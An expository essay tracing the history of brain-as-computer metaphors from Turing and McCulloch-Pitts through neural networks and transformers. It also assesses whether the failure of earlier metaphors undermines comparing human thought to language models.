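In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations, often for a living. Turing (1936) described such a person in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem", asks for a mechanical procedure that can tell whether any given formula of logic is provable. To prove that there is none, Turing needed an exact account of what a mechanical procedure is, and he based it on what people do when they calculate on paper.

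Turing imagines a person calculating on squared paper, like that in a child's arithmetic book. Calculation never needs the second dimension, so the paper can be a long tape. The number of symbols must be finite, because otherwise some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only so many squares at a time. For example, nobody can tell fifteen nines in a row from sixteen at a glance. The person also has only a finite number of "states of mind". At each step, the person changes one symbol or moves their gaze a short way along the tape, and may also change their state of mind. What the person does next depends only on the present state of mind and the symbols in view.

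A machine with a tape, a finite number of internal states and a table of rules can do all of this. One of Turing's examples prints 0 and 1 alternately and endlessly, using four states. In the first state, the machine prints 0 and moves one square right. In the second, it moves right again. In the third, it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth, it moves right and returns to the first state. In case "state of mind" seemed too vague, Turing added that a person could stop after any step and leave a note saying how to go on, which would replace the state of mind.

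He also described a universal machine, which can compute whatever any other such machine computes if its tape begins with a coded description of that machine's rules. This idea later encouraged people to think of the mind as a program and the brain as the hardware that happens to run it.

Turing modeled his machine on a person calculating deliberately, in writing, one step at a time. His paper contains nothing about nerves and does not argue that all thinking works this way. People who later described the mind as a computer extended his account of written calculation to the whole mind.

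### A nerve cell as a logical switch

Seven years later, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts applied logic to the nerve cell. Because a cell either fires or doesn't, they treated each firing as a statement that is true or false. They assumed that a cell fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active together, that a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing, that the only delay that matters is at the synapse, and that the connections never change.

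The usual modern version gives each input a weight. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the inputs are active and 0 if they are not. The cell fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold. (The 1943 paper has no adjustable weights, but one cell can have several synapses on another, which comes to much the same as a whole-number weight.) With both weights at 1, the threshold decides which logical operation the cell performs:

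| x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Threshold 2: AND | Threshold 1: OR | "Exclusive or" requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | fires | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | fires | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires | silent |

No choice of weights and threshold gives the last column. The cell must stay silent when neither input is active, so θ has to be greater than 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the cell also fires when both inputs are active, when it should stay silent. A second layer solves the problem. One cell computes OR and another computes AND, and both send their output to a third cell, which has a threshold of 1 and weights of 1 for the OR cell and −1 for the AND cell. When both inputs are active, the third cell receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays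 silent. When only one input is active, it receives 1 and fires.

McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to an illusion. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their net, the cell for "cold" fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two time steps. The cell for "hot" fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. A brief touch therefore sets off only the "hot" cell.

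McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such cells, if given a tape, can compute exactly what Turing's machines can. They concluded that the basic relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic, a suggestion that *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* calls influential but mistaken. Their proofs show only that brain cells could do logic if they were like this, and all three works in their bibliography are about logic. They noted that any such behaviour can come from indefinitely many different nets, so nobody can infer an organism's wiring from what it does. Because the connections in their nets could not change, they replaced a net that learns with an equivalent fixed net containing loops, and said they did not mean this as a factual explanation. A logic circuit needs precise wiring, but in 1955 Pitts conceded that development settles only roughly which types of cell connect in which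 places, never which particular cell will connect to which.

### Von Neumann's comparison

John von Neumann, a mathematician who needed enormous calculations for the atomic bomb project, learned in 1944 that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania were building an electronic calculator, the ENIAC. He became a consultant on its successor, the EDVAC, and in 1945 wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which described a computer that stores its instructions in memory. He drew its circuits in the notation of McCulloch and Pitts, whose paper was the only publication he cited. Their idealised neurons let him work out the machine's logic without choosing its electrical parts.

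Neuroscience soon borrowed from computing in turn. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* recounts that in 1949 McCulloch proposed treating the anatomy of the nervous system as a wiring diagram and the neuron as a relay in a computing machine. By then, von Neumann had already designed a computer out of McCulloch's neurons. Some of the likeness between brains and computers came from that design, so it was poor evidence that brains work like computers.

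Von Neumann himself was more interested in the differences. He worked on a set of lectures about them while dying of cancer, and Yale published the unfinished text in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*. His estimates were rough:

| | Nerve cell or brain | Computer of the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Time before a part can act again | about 0.015 seconds | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 seconds |
| Power used by each part | a billionth of a watt | 5 to 10 watts (vacuum tube), 0.1 watts (transistor) |
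| Volume taken up by each part | 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres |
| Precision | 2 to 3 decimal digits | 10 to 12 decimal digits |
| Memory | up to 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits | 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits |

The memory figure assumes that people never truly forget anything, which few would now accept. The other figures led him to expect that a brain, with its small, slow nerve cells, would do many things at once, whereas a computer with few, fast parts would do them one after another. He warned that the two arrangements are not always interchangeable, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

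His other conclusion was that the brain can't rely on long chains of calculation, because of the way nerves represent quantities. A stronger stimulus makes a nerve fire more often, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, so the message is carried by a statistical property of the pulses, their rate. This is imprecise but robust. Losing one pulse in a hundred changes the message by 1 per cent, whereas losing the first digit of 100 in binary (1100100) turns it into 36. But small errors grow in a long chain of calculations, which is why computers need ten or twelve decimal digits, and the brain works with only two or three. Von Neumann pointed out that the retina reorganises an image in only three successive synapses.

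He inferred that the brain's system of calculation must be built differently from written mathematics. Mathematics might be a secondary language that runs on top of that system, much as one computer can imitate another. If he was right, Turing's clerk is a poor guide to how the brain works, even when a person is doing calculations.

Two of von Neumann's contrasts have since weakened. The chips that run language models do thousands of multiplications at once, and developers often store a model's numbers in 8 bits, which distinguish 256 values, or a little over two decimal digits. But the chips still represent numbers with positional digits rather than pulse rates, so losing a leading digit still matters much more than losing a pulse. Von Neumann left open where the brain keeps its memory, but mentioned as one possibility that the connections between cells change with use. The networks that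 led to language models rely on that idea.

### Cybernetics

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It had to use an aeroplane's recent path to predict where the plane would be when the shell arrived. They became interested in feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its goal and its present state and acts to reduce it. If the correction is too strong, the system overshoots and swings back and forth. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this. He told them that when people with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, reach for something, their hand swings more and more wildly.

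Wiener named the study of control and communication in animals and machines in *Cybernetics* (1948). McCulloch and Pitts had already written that nets which respond to a gap between their current state and a goal by reducing it "exhibit purposive behavior". Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that historians and scientists often call their paper a landmark of the field. Feedback explained how something without a mind could pursue a goal. But the same feedback diagram fits a thermostat, a gun and an arm, so it explains little about how the brain's parts carry out feedback.

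### Thought as the manipulation of symbols

From the 1950s, researchers developed this early work in two directions. One group kept the logic and largely ignored the neurons. By 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. For their next program, the General Problem Solver, they asked people to think aloud while working on logic problems and compared the transcripts with the program's steps, to test whether it solved problems the same way people did.

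In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, a device that stores and rearranges symbols according to rules, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Language models make the "necessary" part look doubtful. They run on computers, which are symbol systems in a trivial sense, but nobody gave the models rules about the things their words stand for.

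The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking takes place in an inner language whose sentences have parts, as spoken sentences do. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument against neural networks:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The inner language explains this, because both thoughts have the same parts in a different order.
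3. A network whose states have no such parts could have one thought without the other, so it leaves the fact unexplained.
4. A network whose states do have such parts is only a way of building a symbol system.

Their opponents disputed step 4. A network might learn to respond to who does what to whom without storing separate symbols for John, Mary and loving and combining them by rule. People could find out whether this is possible by training networks.

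### Networks that learn

The other group kept the neurons but gave up the fixed wiring. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of threshold units whose weights change with experience. He thought the brain might never store images of sensory patterns, and that it keeps new connections instead. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* quotes him as arguing that someone who understood the brain's wiring could reconstruct an organism's memories as the original sensory patterns, but in the 1958 paper he was stating a view he opposed.

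The standard learning rule for a perceptron adds the inputs to the weights if a unit stays silent when it should fire, and subtracts them if it fires when it should stay silent. A single unit with a threshold of 1 and both weights at 0 can learn OR this way. It wrongly stays silent for (1, 0), so the weights become 1 and 0. It is wrong again for (0, 1), so they become 1 and 1, which is correct for every case. If the unit is taught "exclusive or" from the same starting weights, the first two examples again bring them to 1 and 1. But it then wrongly fires for (1, 1), so the subtraction returns both weights to 0 and the cycle repeats for ever.

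Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). A second layer overcomes this one, as the McCulloch-Pitts construction shows, but the simple rule doesn't say how to correct units in the middle, because nobody has specified what those units should do. The solution that caught on was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986. Instead of a sharp threshold, each unit has a smooth curve, so that a slight change in a weight slightly changes the output. If w is a weight leading to a middle unit with activity h, y is the output and E the error, then

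∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

and the algorithm shifts w in the direction that reduces E. McCulloch and Pitts had been able to use logic because neurons either fire or don't. To make networks learn, researchers had to drop that property from the model.

### Elman's next-word network

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, used backpropagation to train a network to predict the next word. He wanted to know whether a network could discover any of the abstract structure of sentences, which linguists generally described with symbols and rules.

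A network that reads one word at a time needs some memory of the words before. Elman provided it by copying the activity of the middle units after each word and feeding it back in with the next word. The network's state thus depended on the present word and, through the copy, on everything before it. He rejected presenting the whole sequence at once because the network would need something to hold the input until it was complete, and he doubted that brains have that. That method would also set a maximum length, and the same pattern shifted by a few places would look like a quite different input.

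Elman first tried the network on a stream of 3,000 digits in which every third digit was the "exclusive or" of the two before it and the others were random. After 600 passes, the errors fell at every third digit, the only places where prediction was possible. He then trained the network on sentences written as letters with no spaces. The error was high at the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on, so the peaks roughly marked where words began. Elman warned against taking this as a model of how people learn words, since "prediction is not the major goal of the language learner".

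For the main experiment, a program made up 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. Joined without punctuation, they formed a stream of 27,534 words that ran like "woman smash plate cat move man break car". Each word's code was a row of 31 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, so the code for "cat" was no more similar to the code for "dog" than to the code for "smash". The network had 150 middle units and went through the stream six times, predicting the next word at each step.

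The network couldn't predict exactly, because many words can follow "woman". The fair test was whether its outputs matched how often each possible word actually came next. On a scale where 1 means the proportions match perfectly, it averaged 0.916. Elman then averaged the middle units' activity for each word over all the places where it occurred, and grouped words with similar averages. The groups separated verbs from nouns and, among the nouns, living things from objects, humans from other animals, and large animals from small ones. The objects included groups of breakable and edible things.

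The network recovered these classes from word order alone. It had no labels for them, although Elman's program had used such classes to write the sentences. It could identify edible things only as words that come after verbs like "eat". Tony Plate pointed out to Elman the further problem that averaging could produce similar groups even in an untrained network, because words of the same class follow the same kinds of words and the middle units respond strongly to what came before. Elman agreed that someone should check the result on single occurrences of words. This problem does not affect the score of 0.916, because it measures the predictions directly.

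Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already trained the same design, which Elman had circulated earlier, on strings from a small artificial grammar, and found that it could learn to recognise them perfectly. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used harder sentences, with relative clauses inside one another. In "the boy who the girls chase runs", for example, "runs" has to agree with "boy" and not with the nearer "girls". Such work made it much less safe to assume that a system needs built-in grammatical symbols to behave as if it had them. It did not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument covers every thought a person can have.

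### From the recurrent network to the transformer

Today's language models are still trained on Elman's task with backpropagation, but they drop the copied state that gave his network its memory. In the early 2010s engineers built translation systems from larger recurrent networks, which encoded a whole sentence as one list of numbers before translating it and did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use every word of the original as it wrote each word of the translation, a method they called attention. The word comes from psychology, and some earlier image networks had imitated the way people move their eyes, but the new mechanism was designed to solve a problem in translation.

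In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which kept attention but removed recurrence. A recurrent network has to finish one word before starting the next, so it can't make full use of chips that do many calculations at once. In a transformer that predicts text, each token's list of numbers produces three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. The model multiplies a token's query, number by number, with the key of each token up to and including its own, and adds up the products to get a score for each. The softmax function turns the scores into weights. For example, if there were only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The model then adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

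The transformer returned to an approach Elman had rejected. It takes in a long stretch of text at once, needs extra numbers to mark each token's position, and can only handle input up to a maximum length. Elman's objections were partly about what a brain could plausibly do, which engineers had no reason to care about.

Language models inherit the small network in each layer from McCulloch and Pitts, by way of Rosenblatt. Its units still add up weighted inputs and pass the total through a curve. But the model computes the weights that attention gives to earlier tokens afresh for every text, whereas the connections in the 1943 nets never changed.

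The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who co-invented the Boltzmann machine (a network whose units fire partly at random), stresses biology's influence on AI. In *Are brains and AI converging?* (2024), he points out that the layout of the visual cortex inspired the convolutional networks used for images. He also suggests that the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help choose and sequence actions, could be working like a transformer's attention. He made this comparison after transformers were invented, and he offers no experiment to support it.

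Engineers put weighted sums into networks because they had read about neurons, so it is no surprise that brains and networks both use them. But they developed the transformer's attention to translate sentences and use their chips efficiently. If neuroscientists found the same operation in the brain, that would be a more significant similarity. It would suggest that attention is a good way to handle long sequences, in brains as well as machines.

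## Whether the failure of past metaphors counts against the present one

According to the argument from history, every age has compared the mind to its leading technology, all these comparisons failed, and the comparison with language models will fail too. Both premises are only partly true. Even if every past comparison had failed, that would mainly show that people accept such comparisons too easily. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the latest comparison is false.

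### Four versions of the argument

The best-known list of past metaphors for the brain is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains and Science* (1986), the text of lectures he gave in 1984. Searle recalled that in his childhood people were sure the brain was a telephone switchboard. He also listed Sherrington's comparison of the brain to a telegraph system, Freud's to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, Leibniz's to a mill and a Greek comparison to a catapult. He used the list to explain why people accept cognitivism, the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by something like a computer program. He thought that because we understand the brain poorly, we are tempted to model it on the latest technology, and he called this a "somewhat disreputable" reason for accepting the view. His case against cognitivism rested on other arguments.

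John Daugman, who works on vision and computing, warned in his 1990 essay "Brain Metaphor and Brain Theory" that a new metaphor can feel liberating at first and later restrict thought. He suspected that the enthusiasm for computation was partly a matter of fashion.

In *The empty brain* (2016), the psychologist Robert Epstein listed six explanations of human intelligence from a book by George Zarkadakis: clay that a god brought to life, flowing fluids, springs and gears, electricity and chemistry, the telegraph, and the computer. He predicted that people will "certainly" cast aside the computer metaphor, as they did the earlier ones.

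The biologist Matthew Cobb is more careful. He expects other metaphors to follow the computer, but he doesn't conclude that the comparison is false. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, he says that metaphors both illuminate a subject and limit how people think about it, and he expects future ones to come from technology that nobody knows yet. But he saw no sign that the wiring diagram had trapped neuroscientists, and Cowles notes that Cobb's book on the history of brain science warns against thinking that new machines cause theories to change.

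### Did every age use its leading technology?

Popular lists of past metaphors for the brain contain many errors. Searle mentioned the catapult only as something he had been told, and he named no Greek who believed it. Leibniz described his mill to argue that a machine could not perceive, but North Coast Journal says he pictured the brain as a mill. Sherrington's famous image was a loom, which was not the leading technology of 1940.

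Epstein's history has similar problems. He writes that Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph, but Helmholtz was comparing nerves to telegraph wires. He traces the theory of the four humours to the hydraulic engineering of the third century BC, but Greek physicians were writing about the humours a century earlier. He also says von Neumann stated "flatly" that the nervous system is "prima facie digital". But "prima facie" means "at first sight", and von Neumann went on to argue that nerves carry quantities by the rate of their pulses.

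Writers who list past metaphors for the brain disagree about Freud's. Searle says Freud compared the brain to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, while the psychologist Gary Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, says he compared it to a steam engine. Freud wrote of mental energy that builds up and needs release, which fits a boiler, a dam or a battery about equally well. In 1925 he compared memory to the Mystic Writing-Pad, a child's toy that was not the leading technology of the time. It had a sheet over a slab of wax, and lifting the sheet cleared the writing but left traces in the wax.

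Some comparisons with new technology never caught on. Cobb's example is the hologram, which he says brought little insight and few followers. In a hologram, a photographic plate records the pattern that laser light makes after bouncing off an object, and each piece of the plate can reproduce the whole scene, though less sharply. In 1969 the neuroscientist Karl Pribram suggested that memory works like this, which would explain why brain damage rarely wipes out one particular memory.

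Daniel Graham's *An Internet in Your Head* proposes the internet as the new metaphor for the brain. The comparison suits a brain whose connections change and whose parts share the work. But engineers designed the internet to keep running when it loses key parts, whereas damage to one area of the brain can destroy an ability. Cobb calls the comparison "relatively rare", though the internet should have replaced the computer by now if every age compared the brain to its leading technology.

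*Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors* (1983) provides the best systematic evidence. Gentner and Grudin read the first issue of *Psychological Review* from each of nine years between 1894 and 1975 and collected 265 metaphors for the mind. In the issues up to 1915, most were about space or living things. Psychologists described ideas as struggling with one another or hiding in the background, and one wrote that lying makes the mind wary or strong, as if from swimming against a stream. Only five of these early metaphors came from what Gentner and Grudin called systems, mostly machines, mathematics and physics. Such metaphors dominated only in the issues from 1955 onwards. So American psychologists mostly wrote about the mind in other terms during the great age of the telegraph and telephone. The sample is small and comes from a single journal, but Gentner and Grudin took whatever metaphors they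 found, which the compilers of the popular lists did not.

Those compilers start with comparisons people made and look for the machine that inspired each one. If they started with the machines, they would find some, such as the aeroplane and the nuclear reactor, on which nobody built a well-known theory of the mind. The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form, that scientists have often borrowed from the communication and control devices of their time.

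### Did each comparison fail?

Marcus accepts that science has a "poor track record" with such comparisons, but several of them produced useful ideas. Physiologists kept the reflex from Descartes's comparison with fountains, the cable equation from the telegraph and the wiring diagram from the telephone exchange. The hologram contributed less, because the idea that a single memory involves many cells predates it.

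*The brain and the computer* calls the computer the "most grossly misleading metaphor of all", yet credits it with a model of the single neuron, a mathematical theory of networks, and a machine on which neuroscientists could run simulations. The paper also criticizes the fashion for borrowing from physics, including the physics of spin glasses (disordered magnets). But John Hopfield used similar mathematics in 1982 to design a network that recovers a complete stored pattern from a damaged one. The Boltzmann machine developed from his network, and Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the machine's inventors.

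A sceptic can answer that the comparisons themselves did not survive in these cases, since nobody now thinks a nerve is a telegraph wire. That is a fair point about literal claims, which have a bad record, but models that borrow only some relations have done much better. The claim that human thinking is the same kind of computation as next-token prediction is literal, so the bad record applies to it. The record gives much less reason to doubt researchers such as Futrell and Mahowald, who use language models to suggest hypotheses about the brain.

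### Does past failure make present failure likely?

Suppose that there were six earlier comparisons and all six failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a record, gives the probability that the next one fails as

(f + 1)/(n + 2)

where f is the number of failures in n attempts. Six failures out of six give 7/8. If we count the telegraph as a success, the figure drops to 6/8. The rule treats the attempts as equivalent, like tosses of the same coin, which can't be right here because later theorists knew far more about the brain. But even 7/8 is not a strong reason for rejecting the comparison. It means odds of 7 to 1 against, and a finding that is seven times as likely if the comparison is right as if it is wrong would make the odds even. Brain recordings or learning experiments could provide such a finding, or one that points the other way.

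The failure of past metaphors is also weak evidence about whether the present one is right, because we should expect much the same record in either case. Someone who finds their lost keys has usually looked in several wrong places first, and a science that eventually explains the brain correctly will have a series of wrong explanations behind it.

Theories of the mind that don't use machine metaphors have failed too. Searle also lists attempts to bridge the gap between mind and brain that disappointed him. They include behaviourism, game theory and sociobiology, none of which compares the brain to a machine. If most theories of the mind fail, a theory that rejects machine metaphors also starts with a low chance of success.

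Past disappointments can also stop being a good guide to the present. In the same lecture, Searle dismissed as nonsense the idea that household robots would soon "amuse us with lively conversation". He was right about the 1980s, but people now have lively conversations with computers every day.

The failure of past metaphors does weaken one kind of evidence for the present one, the feeling that the likeness is obvious. According to Searle, people asked "What else could it be?" about the telephone switchboard. If each new machine has seemed an irresistible model of the mind, it means little that the language model does too. This argument, which is close to how Searle used his list of past metaphors, is a good objection to anyone who believes in the likeness mainly because the machine talks well, but it has no force against someone who argues from measurements.

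### Have the metaphors improved?

One reply is that the comparisons have become better over time. Gentner and Grudin contrast two examples. In 1894 an author wrote that memory moves more easily from a name to a person than the other way, as a fish swims more easily down to the ocean than back. Nothing further follows from the fish. In 1955 a theory of learning used the equation

θ = r/(r + i)

where θ is the rate of learning, r the number of relevant cues and i the number of irrelevant ones. With three relevant cues and one irrelevant cue, θ is 0.75. Adding two more irrelevant cues lowers it to 0.5, so learning should slow down by a definite amount, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

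Gentner and Grudin warned that we view the mind through the metaphors of our own time, though they were tempted to conclude that the newer metaphors were better. They also noted that computer language can be as vague as any other. "Searching" and "retrieving" describe people as well as machines, and one box in a flow chart can stand for a step that would itself take a whole mind to carry out. A precise theory can also be false, as Descartes's theory of the nerves was. Still, a precise comparison is easier to test, and a language model, which assigns a number to every possible next word, is more precise than any earlier candidate.

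### Is "computer" the name of a gadget?

Another reply is that computation has a mathematical definition, so comparing the brain to a computer is unlike comparing it to a clock. David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this reply to Epstein in *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (Nautilus, 2016). He thinks Epstein mixes up mathematics, mathematical models and metaphors. Turing's definition covers any step-by-step procedure, whatever carries it out, and information theory measures how far a signal reduces uncertainty. Krakauer argues that this mathematics applies to the brain because it lets engineers build cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. The implants show that engineers understand the nerve's signals well enough to imitate them, but that is far from a theory of thinking.

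Freethought Blogs' *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016) mocks Epstein with an invented conversation in which someone insists that a flying machine can't fly because it has no feathers. Marcus similarly argues that aeroplanes don't fly like birds but are subject to the same forces. He thinks the brain is some kind of computer and suggests starting from the field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small blocks that engineers can reconfigure for different jobs. He doesn't believe the brain is literally such a chip.

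The neuroscientist Romain Brette disputes the definition in *Brains as computers*. He holds that a computer is a programmable machine, so anyone who calls the brain a computer has to explain who programs it. If evolution does, or if the brain programs itself by learning, he thinks "program" is a metaphor again. In *The brain is a computer is a brain*, Baria and Cross (2021) allow that the claim may be literally true in the mathematical sense, but say it can still mislead people who think of a computer as a laptop. Similarly, a gun is literally a hole-puncher, but it would be unwise to promote that description to the public.

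Whoever is right about the definition, this reply defends only the broad claim that the brain computes. The claim that it computes as a language model does concerns one particular kind of machine, so it is more like the comparison with the switchboard. A brain and a language model could both compute and still work differently, just as an aeroplane and a bird both fly although the aeroplane doesn't flap its wings.

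### Epstein's own evidence

Epstein also argues that the idea of the brain as an information processor rests on a bad syllogism: computers behave intelligently and process information, so everything that behaves intelligently processes information. He is right that the inference is invalid, but the idea has other support. McCulloch and Pitts, for example, started from the way nerve cells fire.

Epstein gives two examples of behaviour that he thinks needs no information processing. In the first, he asks a student to draw a dollar bill from memory and then to copy a real one. The drawing from memory is always much worse, although the student has seen thousands of bills. Epstein concludes that the student's brain has changed in a way that helps them draw a bill, but stores no representation of one. The drawing shows that the brain keeps no exact copy, but the student can still draw something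 recognisable, so some information about the bill must have survived in the changed brain.

A learning network holds information in roughly this way, through changed connections rather than a stored picture. Language models can recite some texts word for word, but training mostly adjusts their weights without storing the texts. So the first example counts against comparing the brain to a laptop, but if anything it makes the brain look more like a neural network.

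The second example is a baseball player catching a fly ball. A 1995 paper by Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed that the player can reach the ball without calculating where it will land, by running so that it seems to travel in a straight line against the background. Epstein calls this "completely free of computations". But the player has to notice when the path starts to curve and change course to straighten it, which is the kind of feedback that the cyberneticists studied. If McBeath is right, the player's brain does not build an internal model of the ball's flight, but it still does a calculation, though a simpler one than a physicist would do.

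### Did engineers copy the brain in the first place?

Another reply is that artificial neural networks, unlike the older machines, began as simplified models of nerve cells. NIAS's *Francesco Battaglia*, a Dutch research institute's page about a neuroscientist, accepts that theories of the brain have followed the technology of their time. It adds that modern neuroscience is more closely linked to computing than earlier theories were to clockwork, because it grew out of the same ideas as cybernetics and artificial intelligence.

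Artificial neural networks were modeled on neurons, which sets them apart from clocks and telegraphs. But Vaucanson also built his mechanical flute player to copy a human being, and copying one feature of a person or a neuron doesn't guarantee that the other features match.

### Tools that become theories

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1996) argue in *Mind as Computer* that scientists turn their own research tools into theories of the mind. A scientist who works with a tool every day gets a new idea about the mind from it, and colleagues accept the idea more readily once they use the tool themselves. This explains more than the claim about leading technologies does, because it accounts for why psychologists compared the mind to computers, which they had in their laboratories, and not to nuclear reactors, which they didn't.

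Their first case is statistics. Before psychologists learned modern statistical testing, which became standard in their field around 1955, hardly any of them had described perception or thought as statistical inference. Afterwards many did. Take a listener who has to detect a faint tone in noise. Older theories gave the listener a threshold, a loudness above which the tone is audible. Signal detection theory treats the listener as someone testing a hypothesis, who has to balance the risk of reporting a tone that isn't there against the risk of missing one that is. The mathematics is the same as in the statistical tests of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The theory also changed what experimenters recorded, because they now had to count both kinds of error. (Radar engineering was another source of the theory, so the statistics in psychologists' own laboratories may not deserve all the credit.)

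The second case is the computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954 and later that summer began to think of people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. He later wrote that, because computers do one thing at a time, it was natural to suppose that people do too.

Other psychologists were slow to follow. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1965–66, the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them spent on debugging and maintenance, and as late as 1969 the centre was not using it to simulate thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein date wide acceptance to the arrival of personal computers in the late 1970s, but the dates don't fit perfectly. They cite Simon's estimate that the number of researchers taking his approach at his university doubled or tripled between about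 1973 and 1979, a period that began before Apple started selling computers in 1976. Ulric Neisser's 1967 textbook *Cognitive Psychology* had already compared the study of the mind to working out a computer's program.

Simon liked the thesis but thought it one-sided. He replied that the computer was crucial, but that only people already wondering how to describe humans as information processors could have used it this way. He also denied that he was using a metaphor. In his view, a program that simulates thinking is a theory and has the same standing as a physicist's equations.

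The influence also ran from people to machines. During the French Revolution the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised a workforce like a factory to calculate new mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulae, seven or eight trained people worked below them, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions. Charles Babbage then set out to replace the workers with a machine. When Newell and Simon first tried out the Logic Theorist, Simon's wife, children and students each acted out a part of the program.

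Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account may partly explain why psychologists adopted the computer as a model of the mind, but the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Signal detection theory came from a tool, and researchers still use it because it predicts how people's errors shift when the consequences of each kind of error change. Researchers now use language models to write code, score answers and stand in for human participants. On Gigerenzer and Goldstein's account, this should make them more willing to believe that the mind works like a language model, whatever the evidence.

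### LLMorphism

Capraro predicts something similar about anyone who talks to chatbots. He thinks LLMorphism could spread in two ways. In analogical transfer, people notice that humans and language models produce similar text and assume they share other features, such as next-token prediction. In metaphorical availability, terms such as "prompting", "training data" and "hallucination" enter everyday speech, and people use them to describe their own memory or creativity. He cites earlier machine metaphors to illustrate this second mechanism. Like Searle, he uses them to explain why people might hold the belief, but he argues against it on other grounds.

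LLMorphism is a special case of the habit of describing people in machine terms, which R. H. Waters named mechanomorphism in 1948. People had this habit long before chatbots. Baria and Cross quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that writers on computer-assisted learning had reduced education to something like building conditional reflexes.

Capraro distinguishes LLMorphism from two respectable theories, computationalism and predictive processing. He describes computationalism as the view that the mind manipulates symbols according to formal rules. That description fits Fodor, and Newell and Simon, but it leaves out people who think the brain computes as a learning network does, and their view is less clearly distinct from LLMorphism. Predictive processing is the family of theories that includes predictive coding. In these theories, the brain constantly predicts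 its sensory input and revises its model of the world when those predictions are wrong. Capraro points out that many versions give the body and its actions a central role. Someone can accept predictive processing without thinking that understanding consists of generating text.

He gives no data on how common LLMorphism is, and he presents its possible effects on work, medicine and the law as hypotheses. He proposes a questionnaire that might cover four beliefs:

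- thought and speech are next-token prediction
- learning is the extraction of statistical patterns, and creativity is their recombination
- people make up the explanations of their own behaviour afterwards
- reasoning aims at plausible answers more than true ones

He also suggests experiments that vary how much people use language models and then measure how they describe human thinking. He doesn't predict the result, since heavy use might strengthen the belief or make the differences easier to see.

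Capraro counts only biased beliefs as LLMorphism. Agreement with the four statements would not by itself show bias, so the questionnaire would also need questions about people's reasons.

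## Whether the brain literally computes

The argument that human thinking resembles a language model's prediction starts from the premise that the brain computes. Whether that is literally true depends on what "compute" means, and people on both sides often leave the word undefined.

### Three definitions

Most people think of a computer as a machine that runs a stored program, a list of instructions that the user can replace. The same laptop can play chess and do accounts.

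In a second definition, often used by computer scientists, a computer is any physical thing, electronic or not, that could compute every computable function if it had unlimited time and memory. A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input, such as "add these two numbers" or "say whether this number is prime". It is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the right output for every input. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing each defined "procedure" exactly, Church with a logical notation and Turing with his tape machine, and the two definitions turned out to cover the same functions.

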